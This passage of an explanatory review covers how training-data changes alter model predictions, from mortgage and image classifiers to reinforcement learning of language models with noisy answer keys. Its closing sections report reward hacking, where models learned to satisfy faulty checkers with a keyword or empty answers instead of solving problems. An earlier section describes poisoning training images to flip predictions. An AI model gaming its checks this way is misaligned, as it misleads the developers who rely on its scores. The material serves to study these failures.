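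George and colleagues applied their method to about 13 million mortgages from the American mortgage company Fannie Mae. They trained boosted decision trees on three-quarters of the data to predict whether a borrower would fall 30 days behind on payments. For 98% of the loans, regret was below 0.0001, which corresponds to a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The other 2% amount to about 200,000 loans in the training data alone. The highest regret was 0.022, a standard deviation of about 15 points. Loans whose borrowers had fallen behind were more likely to have high regret.

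These estimates depend on how accurate the first model is. In tests with known probabilities, the method usually gave reasonable results, but in a dataset of about 41,000 bank customers it underestimated the regret of some people in three groups of 14, 16 and 80. The method also fails if the first model is certain about every label, because the new labels are then always the same and the estimated regret is zero. This could be a serious problem for a deep network that has memorised its training labels. George and colleagues tested only logistic regression and models built from decision trees.

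Redrawing all the labels also changes the training data much more than altering one record does. If every borrower had a 2% chance of falling behind, about 4% of the labels would differ between two draws, or about 400,000 in a training set of 10 million loans. Most predictions still barely moved, which is good evidence that a single label has little influence on them in that model.

### Neighbouring datasets

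Ganesh and colleagues ask how the Rashomon set changes with the data. They call two datasets k-neighbouring if they have the same size n and differ in exactly k records, where k is much smaller than n. For example, the bank chooses between neighbouring datasets when it decides how to fill in missing incomes, since most records stay the same.

Their theorem compares two datasets that differ in one record. It measures how hard a dataset is by the overlap between its two classes. If P₀(x) and P₁(x) describe how common the features x are among people who default and people who repay, then

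overlap = ∫ min(P₀(x), P₁(x)) dx

The overlap is 0 if the two groups never share the same features and 1 if their features have the same distribution. Call the two differing records the hard one and the easy one. The theorem assumes that the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and that the two classes have the same shares in both datasets. It also requires two conditions:

- Every model in either Rashomon set has at least as high a loss on the hard record as on the easy one.
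- The same is true of the best possible model for each dataset.

The dataset with the hard record then has at least as much overlap as the one without it. With the same threshold for both datasets, every model in its Rashomon set is also in the other dataset's, so its ambiguity can't be higher.

Suppose the bank has 100 loans and accepts models that make at most 10 mistakes. The two datasets share 99 loans. The last is either a typical loan, which every good model gets right, or a loan to a wealthy applicant who unexpectedly defaulted, which every good model gets wrong. A model that makes 10 mistakes on the shared loans passes with the typical loan but fails with the unexpected default, while a model that makes 9 passes with either. Fewer models therefore pass on the dataset with the unexpected default, and they have fewer opportunities to disagree.

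Earlier research found the opposite, that more overlap goes with more multiplicity, but it compared different tasks and set a separate threshold for each. If the bank raised its limit to 11 mistakes because its data had become harder, the excluded model would qualify again. Ganesh and colleagues argue that the standard for a good model should depend on the task and not on how the developer processed the data.

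That is reasonable if the bank has fixed its standard in advance. But less ambiguity under a fixed threshold doesn't mean the remaining models agree more closely. Suppose two of three models are identical and the third disagrees with them on 12% of people. The average flip rate over the three pairs is 8%. Excluding one of the identical models raises the average to 12%.

The first condition also fails when both differing records are borderline, because good models may then disagree about which is harder. When several records differ, the general claim is only a conjecture. Ganesh and colleagues tested it by adding 100 records at a time, chosen in various ways, to a dataset for predicting income. On average, ambiguity was lower when overlap was greater, but the strength of the relationship varied widely, with rank correlations from −0.44 to −0.84 for logistic regression and from −0.01 to −0.41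 for random forests.

In another experiment on income prediction, they deleted values from the training data at random and compared ways of filling the gaps. One of their own methods filled each gap with whichever of five standard fillings left a model least confident about the record, and another used the one that left it most confident. Across these methods, ambiguity ranged from 14% to 24%, while accuracy stayed similar.

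The range shows how much a developer can deliberately change ambiguity, and two ordinary methods may differ much less. It means that good models could disagree about more people, not that 10% of people received a different decision. The difference between the two methods grew as more values went missing, but more missing values also make the datasets less similar. The models were also small, and the only neural network had a single hidden layer with ten units.

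The example with 100 loans suggests that replacing one record among 50,000 would hardly change the Rashomon set. The replacement changes any model's number of mistakes by at most one, so only models right at the threshold can enter or leave the set. If many predictions flip after such a change, training probably arrived at a different member of almost the same set.

### How far the parallel holds

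In CoinRun, the two goals lead to the same result on every ordinary level, so they can't be distinguished by testing on new levels of the usual kind. The difference appears only when someone moves the coin. But the medical models disagreed even on ordinary test images from the same collections as their training data. A hospital could discover such disagreement by training a second model and comparing the two, without having to think of an unusual case.

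This difference depends partly on how hard the task is. Two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so if each has an error rate of 1%, they disagree on at most 2% of cases. If both are always right on ordinary cases, they can disagree only on other cases, as happens in CoinRun. Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite research by D'Amour and colleagues (2022) in which retraining supervised models with new seeds changed their performance on unfamiliar data but not their test performance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also mention a classifier that treated skin lesions as malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph.

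The ruler is much like the right-hand end of the level. If rulers appear only next to malignant lesions in the training photographs, a rule based on rulers and a rule based on the lesions themselves fit the photographs equally well. Adding photographs of harmless lesions next to rulers would distinguish the two rules, much as moving the coins did.

A few extra records can decide between two rules that the rest of the data leave tied, but they are less likely to settle conflicts that come from uncertain outcomes. When borrowers with the same features sometimes repay and sometimes default, a new record can support either prediction, depending on how that loan turned out. Halving the standard deviation in the formula for regret takes four times as many similar borrowers, and a small change to the data can't make a borderline applicant's outcome certain.

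## Removing or altering a few examples in supervised learning

In *Leave-one-out Unfairness*, Black and Fredrikson deleted single records from real datasets, trained again, and counted how many people's predictions changed. They define the leave-one-out unfairness of a person x as

max over i and k of | Pr[x gets outcome k | D] − Pr[x gets outcome k | D without record i] |

where D is the training data and the probabilities are over the random choices in training. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the size of the largest systematic influence that any one record has on x. If the bank approves an applicant under 70% of seeds, and the deletion that matters most to her lowers this to 64%, her unfairness is 0.06.

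Black and Fredrikson prove that differential privacy limits this quantity to at most e^ε − 1 + δ, which is about 0.11 when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. Once ε reaches about 0.7, the limit is above 1 and therefore useless.

### Deleting one person at a time

The experiments departed slightly from the definition. To isolate the effect of the deletion, Black and Fredrikson fixed the random seed and the starting weights and made the computer repeat its arithmetic identically. Every probability in the formula is then 0 or 1, so a person counts as affected if any deletion changes her prediction in that one setting. Retraining without each record in turn would have taken too long, so they did this for only 100 randomly chosen records, or 50 for the photographs of faces.

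| Dataset | What the model predicts | Deep accuracy | Linear accuracy | Cases affected by at least one deletion (deep) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Creditworthiness | 75.0% | 74.5% | About 7% |
| Adult (US census) | Income above $50,000 | 84.2% | 84.0% | About 10% |
| Seizure | Epileptic seizure, from brain recordings | 97.4% | 81.1% | About 4% |
| Fashion MNIST | Type of clothing | 91.1% | 83.7% | 6% to 8% |
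| Labeled Faces in the Wild | Whether two photographs show the same person | 87.0% | 57.9% | About 77% |

The figure for faces includes some unrelated noise because the program also generated new pairs of photographs in each run. With fixed pairs and 25 deletions, the share was still about 69%, although accuracy fell to 76%.

Deleting one record affects far fewer people than deleting 100. In the Adult data, Black and Fredrikson removed a 39-year-old man who worked in the service industry and had left school after 11th grade. This changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the dataset. One was for a 51-year-old self-employed woman with a college degree, whose record had no evident connection to his. The model trained with the man's record predicted with 87% confidence that she earned more than $50,000, and the model trained without it predicted that she did not.

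About 10% of people had their prediction changed by at least one of the 100 deletions. If each deletion had changed the predictions of a random 2% of people, about 87% would have been affected at least once, and even at 0.5% per deletion, the figure would be 39%. The changes therefore probably fell repeatedly on the same people. On the Adult dataset, these were mostly people whose predictions were already uncertain. But on most of the datasets, a substantial share of the affected cases had predictions made with more than 90% confidence.

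Black and Fredrikson also trained each model on unchanged data with 100 different seeds and counted the affected cases in the same way. Changing the seed affected more cases than deleting records on Fashion MNIST and German Credit, and fewer on Adult and Seizure. Deleting one record was therefore about as disruptive as changing the seed, as expected from the one-bit experiments. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) identify data order as the dominant source of randomness in training. Deleting a record can also change this order.

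The percentages in the table come from comparisons at a fixed seed, so they measure how many predictions depend on a single record in one training run. Leave-one-out unfairness, which the formula defines using probabilities over all seeds, could be much lower.

### Linear models and adversarial training

When Black and Fredrikson repeated the experiment with linear models, deletions changed substantially fewer predictions, except on the faces, for which a linear model is unsuitable. On every dataset but Fashion MNIST, all the affected predictions had a confidence between 40% and 60%. This makes sense because a deletion shifts a linear model's boundary only slightly, so only inputs close to the boundary can end up on the other side. A deep network's boundary can also shift in places far from the deleted record.

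On German Credit and Adult, the deep network was less than one percentage point more accurate than the linear model. A lender with data like these would gain almost no accuracy from the deep network, and more of its decisions would depend on who else happened to be in the training set.

Other changes to the model had no consistent effect. A shallower network had fewer affected cases on German Credit but more on Seizure. Dataset size didn't explain the differences either. Fashion MNIST has 60,000 training images and German Credit covers fewer than 1,000 people, yet similar shares of their cases were affected. The comparison covers only five datasets, all for different tasks, so it is weak evidence that more data wouldn't help a given bank.

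Adversarial training trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, so that the finished model is less sensitive to small changes in its inputs. On most datasets, this roughly doubled the share of cases affected by deletions, and on Adult one version raised it from about 10% to about 25%. Making a model less sensitive to changes in its inputs can therefore make it more sensitive to changes in its training data. Randomised smoothing, which averages a finished model's predictions over noisy copies of the input, changed the share by less than one percentage point on most datasets.

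### Rare examples and memorisation

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated the systematic influence of single training images. They define an image's memorisation as its influence on its own classification, or how much including it in the training data raises the chance that networks classify it correctly. If networks classify an image correctly 95% of the time when trained with it and 20% of the time when trained without it, its memorisation is 0.75.

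Feldman and Zhang wanted to test an explanation that Feldman had proposed earlier. Many datasets have a long tail, meaning that rare cases together make up a large part of the data. Suppose a network is trained on 5,000 scans of a common tumour and one scan of a rare type. Deleting one of the 5,000 hardly matters because the others are so similar. Without the only scan of the rare tumour, the network can't learn to recognise that type and will probably misclassify the next scan of it. A single scan of a rare tumour may also be impossible to tell apart from a mislabelled scan of a common one, so a network that fits the useful rare examples will fit some errors too.

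Feldman and Zhang trained each network on a random 70% of the data, because measuring influence by deleting one image at a time would have required millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they trained 2,000 networks. Each training image was included for about 1,400 of them and missing for about 600, so they could use the same networks to score every image. The difference in accuracy between networks trained with and without an image has a standard error of at most about 2.4 percentage points.

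They searched for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same category, where the training image had a memorisation of at least 0.25 and raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 pairs. These involved 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, and 1,298 of those test images were paired with only one training image. The two images in a pair usually looked very similar.

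ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images, so at most one in about 800 had an influence this large on any test image in its category. Deleting a random training image would rarely have a systematic effect of that size, which fits with Nguyen and colleagues finding it hard to detect the effects of single images. But about one test image in 40 depended heavily on a single training image.

Training on 70% of the data can exaggerate an image's influence. Suppose two training images are so alike that either one is enough for the network to recognise a certain test image. Deleting one of them from the full dataset changes nothing. In the experiment, however, each image was missing from the training data of about 30% of the networks, and those networks would need the other image. Each would therefore have an influence of about 0.3. But such a test image would have two influential training images,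 so it wouldn't be among the 1,298 with only one.

Removing memorised examples to make a model more stable can reduce its accuracy. About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4%, compared with 2.6% for a random set of the same size. The memorised images were therefore more useful than average, even though they included outliers and wrong labels. Memorisation mattered much less on the handwritten digits of MNIST, which has many similar examples of each digit. Loan records might resemble either dataset, depending on how many unusual borrowers they contain.

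### How many images to remove to change a prediction

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) asked how many training images they would have to remove for networks to misclassify a particular test image. They trained 300,000 small networks on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images. For each test image, they recorded each network's margin, its score for the correct category minus its highest score for a wrong one. A negative margin means the network misclassified the image.

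They then fitted a simple formula for each test image:

predicted margin = θ₀ + sum of θⱼ over all training images j that were included

The weight θⱼ estimates how much training image j adds to the margin. On new random halves of the data, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual margins averaged over 100 networks. The correlation is high partly because some test images are easier than others whatever the training data, but it was also strong for individual test images.

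This is surprising given how often Summers and Dinneen's networks disagreed after training on the same images. Once averaging has removed most of that variation between runs, the result is close to a sum of small contributions from individual training images. The formula can't predict the outcome of a single run.

To estimate the smallest set for a test image, Ilyas and colleagues removed the training images with the largest weights, retrained several networks and checked the average margin. They tried sets of different sizes, estimated the size at which the margin would reach zero, and added 20% to be safe. For more than 90% of the 300 test images they studied, further retraining confirmed that the networks misclassified the image on average.

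For 20% of the test images, removing fewer than 40 training images was enough to cause a misclassification. For about half, it took at most 200 or 250 (the paper gives both numbers), or around 0.5% of the training set. Changing labels required fewer images, with 35 enough for half of the test images. A wrong label removes an image's support for the correct answer and adds support for a wrong one. These numbers are upper limits, because a better search might find smaller sets. Seed noise can't explain them, since the criterion is the average over retrained networks.

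### Random and chosen removals

The set of about 200 training images whose removal flips a prediction is different for each test image, and removing one set doesn't flip the predictions for half of the test images at once. The networks trained on random halves of the data, with 25,000 images missing, still classified about 90% of test images correctly.

An invented example shows why it matters so much which training images are removed. Suppose a test image has a margin of 2, and 200 of the 50,000 training images each contribute 0.01 to it, while the rest contribute nothing. Removing those 200 lowers the margin to 0. A random set of 200 would include an average of only 0.8 of them, so removing it would lower the margin by an average of 0.008. Removing the chosen set has 250 times that effect, although no single deletion lowers the margin by more than 0.01.

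The smallest set therefore measures the worst case. A bank that wants to know what would have happened if a few different people had applied needs to measure the effect of random removals. Black and Fredrikson's measure falls between the two, because they chose the records at random but counted a person as affected if any of the 100 deletions changed the prediction.

The worst case can occur without an attacker, because the training images with the largest weights tend to look like the test image, and people who resemble each other may leave a dataset together. If a clinic withdraws all its scans, for example, the hospital loses scans from a group of similar patients. This could affect the remaining patients of that kind far more than losing the same number of scans at random.

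### Estimating the effect of a deletion without retraining

Few organisations can train 300,000 networks. The influence function is a much cheaper method from statistics that estimates the effect of a deletion from one finished model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning. If z is one of n training records and t is a test case, then removing z changes the loss on t by approximately

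(1/n) · ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the record z at the trained weights, which measures how much that loss changes as the weights change. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H gives a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the average loss curves less. Multiplying by ∇L(t) then converts the change in the weights into a change in the loss on the test case t.

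For example, suppose a model has a single weight w, and its loss on a record with value z is (w − z)²/2. The best w is the average of the records. With 100 records averaging 10, the gradient for a record with value 2 is 10 − 2 = 8, and the curvature is 1. The formula estimates that removing the record raises w by 8/100 = 0.08, while the exact increase is 8/99, or about 0.081.

In logistic regression, a record has more influence if the model fits it badly and if few other records vary in the same direction. For example, the record of an unusual borrower who unexpectedly defaults can change the weights much more than a typical record. This is the linear counterpart of what Feldman and Zhang found for rare images.

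The derivation assumes that training has reached the weights with the lowest possible loss and that the loss is strictly convex. Logistic regression with a small penalty on large weights meets both conditions, and Koh and Liang found that the estimates for it closely matched the effects of actually removing records and retraining. Deep networks meet neither condition, but Koh and Liang argue that the estimates are still useful for them. They tested this on a small image network by removing each of the 100 most influential images, but they continued training from the finished weights instead of retraining from scratch. Their test therefore left out the beginning of training, which is when networks were most sensitive in the experiments by Kwok and colleagues.

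### One altered image

The same mathematics can estimate the effect of altering a training image instead of removing it. It shows which small change to each pixel would most increase the loss on chosen test images. Koh and Liang used this to make the imperceptible change mentioned earlier, which altered one training image and flipped 16 of 30 test predictions. In another test, they chose two training images to alter for each of 591 test images, and this flipped 77% of the predictions.

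Such well-aimed changes can work even where training doesn't amplify small differences, for example when developers train only the last layer of a pretrained network. That layer is a form of logistic regression on the earlier layers' outputs, with a convex loss, so small differences between training runs wouldn't grow. An alteration that shifts its boundary could still flip the predictions for many similar test images at once. Flipping 16 of 30 predictions would then be evidence about well-aimed changes to a nearly linear model, not about instability in deep training.

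Training only the last layer can also hide the influence of ordinary records. Feldman and Zhang tried it as a shortcut, training the whole network once on all the data and then retraining only the last layer on random subsets. This completely failed to detect memorised examples and gave much worse influence estimates. They concluded that most memorisation happens in the deeper layers. The earlier layers had already learned from the images that were left out when the last layer was retrained. A hospital that measured a patient's influence this way could wrongly conclude that the patient's scan had no effect.

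### Why influence scores vary between runs

An influence function is computed for one trained model. A different random seed leads to different weights, which change the gradients and curvature, so an example that looks important in one run may look irrelevant in another.

In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network trained on part of MNIST. They compared two data orders that differed only in which of two images of the same digit came first. One image had a high influence score when it came first and a much lower one when it came second. They also found that influence functions and two other common methods did not consistently identify the same examples as most influential when the data order changed.

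Averaging the scores over seeds would help, but records with the same average effect can still differ in important ways. Panda and colleagues describe two harmful records. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. Both have an average effect of 0.1 points. A developer who trains only once is more likely to benefit from removing the first record, while one who trains many models and keeps the best would rather remove the second.

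They therefore define influence by how easily someone could tell from the results of training whether the record was included. A test for this can wrongly conclude that the record was missing or that it was included, and making the test stricter reduces the first error but increases the second. In their main definition, a record has influence μ if training with it and training without it are as hard to tell apart as two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 whose centres are μ apart. The sign of μ gives the direction of the effect.

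Suppose the test is allowed a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the record was missing. If μ is 0.1, it detects a missing record only 6% of the time, barely better than the 5% expected from guessing. The detection rate is 26% if μ is 1 and 91% if μ is 3. With this definition, a score is large only if the record's effect stands out from the randomness of training, much as an effect on the flip rate has to stand out from the seed baseline.

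Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs with and without the record. Panda and colleagues estimate it from a single run. They estimate the influence at each step by calculating how much an update would change the loss on the test case, once for a batch that includes the record and once for a batch that doesn't. They prove that if every step has an influence μ, then k steps have a combined influence of at most μ√k, so 10,000 steps with an influence of 0.01 each have a combined influence of at most 1.

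The resulting scores were much more consistent between seeds than those of the other methods. Consistent scores aren't necessarily accurate, since a method that gave each record an arbitrary but fixed score would be perfectly consistent. The argument for using bell curves assumes that training consists of many nearly identical steps, which may be a poor approximation if early steps matter far more than later ones, as the results of Kwok and colleagues suggest. A single run also can't show directly how training would have gone without the record.

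### Flipping predictions in logistic regression

Logistic regression can also be sensitive to small changes in its training data, so a bank can't avoid the problem by using it instead of a deep network. Two papers looked for the smallest set of training examples that would flip a given prediction in a logistic regression model. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023) removed the examples, while *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) changed their labels. Both used influence functions to estimate how much each example affected the prediction, then selected the most influential ones until their estimated total effect was large enough to flip it. They then retrained the model to check that the prediction flipped.

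The table shows how often this worked for models that used simple word counts as input, or the borrower's details in the case of the loans:

| Task | Average number removed | Predictions flipped by removal | Predictions flipped by relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 151 | 78% | 72% |
| Essay grades | 134 | 11% | 40% |
| Hate speech | 415 | 60% | 87% |
| Tweets | 177 | 91% | 75% |
| Loan defaults | Not tested | Not tested | 49% |

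The average number of examples removed covers only the predictions for which the method found a set to remove, so it leaves out the most stable predictions. For essay grades, the method found a set for just 12% of test cases.

Yang, Xu and Yu write in the body of their paper that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples would have been enough to flip the prediction for many test cases. Their abstract claims that this can always be done, which their results don't support. Across all tasks and types of input, retraining confirmed the flip for between 39% and 87% of test cases. On the loan data, the method found a set of examples to relabel for 61% of cases, and relabelling them flipped the prediction for 49%. Some of the failures may be due to errors in the influence estimates rather than stable predictions, so a better method might flip more of them.

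Uniform stability allows for such results. In the bank's example with a strongly convex loss, replacing one of 50,000 records could change the expected loss by at most 0.004. Relabelling 2% of the records replaces 1,000 of them, which raises the limit to 4, more than enough to flip any decision. A strict guarantee for one record can therefore be useless for a small percentage of the dataset.

Occasionally, removing one example is enough to reverse a prediction. In the movie data, the model had wrongly classified a favourable review as negative. Yang, Jain and Wallace traced the error to a single unfavourable training review that also mentioned sex and drugs, and report that removing it would have corrected the prediction. They suggest that people could use such findings to contest a decision by arguing that the examples behind it were irrelevant or mislabelled. However, a decision may depend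 on only a few examples and still be correct, for instance when the case is unusual.

Yang, Xu and Yu tested whether the sets could expose biased data. They gave the borrowers in the loan data an arbitrary tag, X or Y, and falsely relabelled 90% of the creditworthy borrowers with tag X as defaulters. For misclassified borrowers with tag X, an average of 60% of the examples in the smallest set had these false labels, compared with 23% for misclassified borrowers with tag Y.

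They also mislabelled a growing share of the training examples at random. Up to 30%, the model's accuracy didn't noticeably decline, but the number of examples needed to flip a prediction clearly fell. A bank that checked only accuracy could miss that its decisions had come to depend on fewer records.

Logistic regression, like deep networks, can be sensitive to a carefully chosen change in the training data. In some tests, removing or relabelling a fairly small set of examples flipped even its confident predictions. This sensitivity doesn't depend on random seeds, because logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has only one best set of weights, and different seeds lead to the same model if training runs long enough.

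Deep networks differ more clearly from linear models in how they respond to a random deletion. When Black and Fredrikson deleted a random record, the linear models' predictions changed almost only in borderline cases, whereas the deep networks also reversed confident predictions. Much of this extra sensitivity looks like the effect of a new random seed, which averaging several networks reduces. But averaging wouldn't help a patient whose diagnosis depends on the only similar scan in the training data.

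## Language models trained by supervised and by reinforcement learning

In the experiments described so far, reinforcement learning agents and supervised models differed in their networks and tasks as well as their training methods. Language models allow a closer comparison because developers can train the same pretrained network further by either method. Pretraining, itself a form of supervised learning, teaches the network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The resulting model can already solve some problems, so neither method has to start from random weights.

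### Demonstrations and checked answers

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as training a model to imitate experts, a form of imitation learning. Developers collect a static dataset of prompts and the responses they want, and the model learns to predict each response token by token.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the dataset contains questions and a way to check the answers, such as the correct number for a maths problem or a set of tests for a computer program. The model writes its own solutions. The usual method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has it write a group of solutions to each question, for instance eight. A checker gives each solution a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, and the advantage of a solution is

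(its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of the eight solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.6. The update uses these advantages in the same way as PPO. If all eight solutions receive the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question in that round.

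GRPO doesn't train a value estimate, so it doesn't bootstrap. It still has a feedback loop, because the model trains on its own solutions and only the questions and the answer key stay fixed.

A wrong answer therefore has different effects under the two methods. If a demonstration contains one, supervised fine-tuning makes that answer more likely, however improbable it was before. In reinforcement learning, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, a wrong answer in the key has this effect only if the model writes it. If the model gives that answer 1% of the time, the chance that it appears in a group of eight solutions is about 8%. If the model gives it 30% of the time, the chance is 94%. When the answer doesn't appear, all eight solutions get a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. When it does appear,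 the update makes it more likely.

### Wrong entries in the answer key

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) measured how much such errors matter. They started from a set of maths questions that Shao and colleagues built in 2025, with wrong answers generated by the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Of 20 supposedly wrong answers sampled at random, eight were right. Some questions had several valid answers, and the checker sometimes missed a correct answer written in a different form.

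To remove the correct answers, Zhu and Kang had another language model, GPT-5 Pro, list every valid answer to each question. They compared the supposedly wrong answers with these lists, first with a program that tests whether two formulas are equal and then with GPT-5 as a judge. Finally they inspected random samples of 100 by hand and found no mistakes in the last one, which suggests an error rate of at most about 3%. The procedure removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 questions with wrong answers. (If only 16.4% had been correct, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more about 1% of the time, so the first sample was either unlucky or a sign that some correct answers remained.)

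They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO separately on this set and on correct answers, and tested it on the 500 problems of MATH-500 and on two years each of the American competitions AIME and AMC. When every training answer was wrong, accuracy was lower than after training on correct answers by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. This model did no better than one rewarded for any solution in the required format. When half of the answers were wrong, models trained with several variants of GRPO, including one designed for noisy rewards, still scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below a model trained with ordinary GRPO on correct answers.

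Half of the answer key is over 6,000 questions, so these results provide little evidence about small perturbations. The lowest noise level, 10%, meant nearly 1,300 wrong answers and lowered average accuracy across five tests by 1.5 points. Two extra mistakes on one 30-question AIME would account for 1.3 of those points. The drop grew steadily with the noise level, which makes a real effect at 10% more plausible. If the effect is real and the errors contribute equally, each wrong answer in the key lowers average accuracy by about a thousandth of a point.

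Zhu and Kang also studied real mistakes, in a dataset for turning questions into database queries. They corrected 372 of the 600 examples, again most of the dataset. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected version than when trained on the original.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested noise levels down to 5%. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 small programming problems. To add noise, they reversed all the test results for a group of solutions at once, with a fixed probability. The average score on 90 other problems was 0.890 without noise and stayed within one point of that at every level up to 20%. But the confidence interval for the difference at 5% ran from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 2.7, so the experiment can't rule out a loss like the one Zhu and Kang found.

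Random errors do little harm because correct solutions still earn more reward on average than wrong ones, so the model still learns in the right direction. Suppose the checker accepts a wrong solution with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b, independently each time. A correct solution then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the difference is 1 − a − b. With 5% errors of each kind, the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.9.

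Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a question came up, but errors in a real answer key or set of tests usually persist. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a set of tests that accepts a certain wrong program will accept it every time, so the error doesn't average out over training.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested persistent errors in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* by replacing correct answers in sets of about 2,000 questions with each model's own most common wrong answer. In most settings, models trained with up to 30% wrong answers were about as accurate as those trained with only correct ones. On maths and science questions, Qwen models kept most of their gains even with 70% wrong answers, while Meta's Llama models got worse from 50%.

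Yang and colleagues compared wrong answers that Qwen3-4B-Base almost never writes with wrong answers that it does write. They trained the model on 800 maths questions and averaged its scores on six sets of test problems. Its average score before this training was 24.8.

| Share of wrong entries | Score if the model never writes the wrong answers | Score if it does write them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
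| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

For the last column, the wrong answers came from the model's latest solutions during training. The errors therefore changed as the model's mistakes changed, which makes them more harmful than fixed errors would be. The table has no score for a fully correct answer key, so it doesn't show how much the first 10% of errors lowered the score.

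Training on correctly labelled questions can also compensate for wrong entries in the answer key. When half of the key was wrong, the model at first improved almost as much on the mislabelled questions as on the rest, because what it learned from the correct entries carried over. It fell behind on the mislabelled questions only later in training.

### Small errors that grow during training

The feedback loop does the most damage when a model can learn to trigger the mistake that earns the reward. Suppose a faulty checker accepts any solution that contains a certain word, and the model initially uses the word in one solution in 1,000. At first, this fault makes the checker wrongly accept at most 0.1% of solutions. But on hard questions, a solution with the word always earns a reward of 1, while the others earn perhaps 0.2 on average, so every update that includes such a solution makes the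 word more common. If the odds of using the word grow by 20% per round, it appears in half of all solutions after 38 rounds. In supervised fine-tuning, a model trained on demonstrations that contain the word one time in 1,000 learns to use it about that often.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the kind of error a checker makes matters more than its error rate. It describes arithmetic experiments in which Egashira and colleagues trained a model with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the word earned a reward only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it.

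The outcome can also depend on the random seed, as it does for game-playing agents. In another experiment in the survey, a language model judged the maths solutions of the model being trained. Training collapsed for 5 of 10 seeds, mostly because the model being trained learned to submit empty answers that the judge accepted.

A small change to supervised data might start such a process. Gupta and Joshi first trained six models on demonstrations, 1.2% of which showed a way to cheat the checker. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Without the demonstrations, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their real performance stopped improving but didn't collapse. The difference between two in six and two in eight is far too small to show that the demonstrations made cheating more common, though they may have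 made it worse where it occurred.

### Training on a few questions or with random rewards

Rahman and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Wang and others that reinforcement learning on a single example can substantially improve a model. Rahman's group trained models on eight questions. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 before its training reward levelled off at step 302. A run on 2,048 questions did no better on the maths tests at that step. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct gained only 10.8 points and levelled off after 55 steps. Llama models needed at least 512 questions to improve meaningfully on new problems.

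If training on eight questions works almost as well as training on 2,048, most of the 2,048 can't be essential for average accuracy. But the model's answers to individual problems might still depend heavily on each of the eight.

The result also raises a doubt about the table from Yang and colleagues. If a question is labeled with a wrong answer that the model never writes, the model just learns nothing from it, so raising the noise from 10% to 30% made another 160 of the 800 questions useless. That seems too few to lower the score by almost six points if a similar model can learn from eight questions. Some of the difference may come from variation between runs.

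Random rewards can improve some models. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2025 study by Shao and colleagues in which rewards unrelated to the answers raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. The gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 questions.

Random rewards raise the probability of each solution as often as they lower it, so something other than the rewards must cause the improvement. One possible cause is clipping, which in GRPO limits how far an update can change the probability of a piece of text. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping strengthens what the model already tends to write, in this case solutions that resemble computer code. Other researchers think clipping has too little effect to explain the improvement. They attribute it to the strength of the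 model, since they found gains outside the Qwen family too. A third explanation is that the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of the problems, while Llama3.1-8B could complete 3.8%.

Zhu and Kang's corrected dataset doesn't settle this dispute, but it undermines another finding by Shao and colleagues, that training on wrong answers works almost as well as training on correct ones. When Zhu and Kang used random numbers as the answer key, the model ended up worse than before training. This test differs from giving random rewards, which go to many solutions, because a random number almost never matches a solution's answer.

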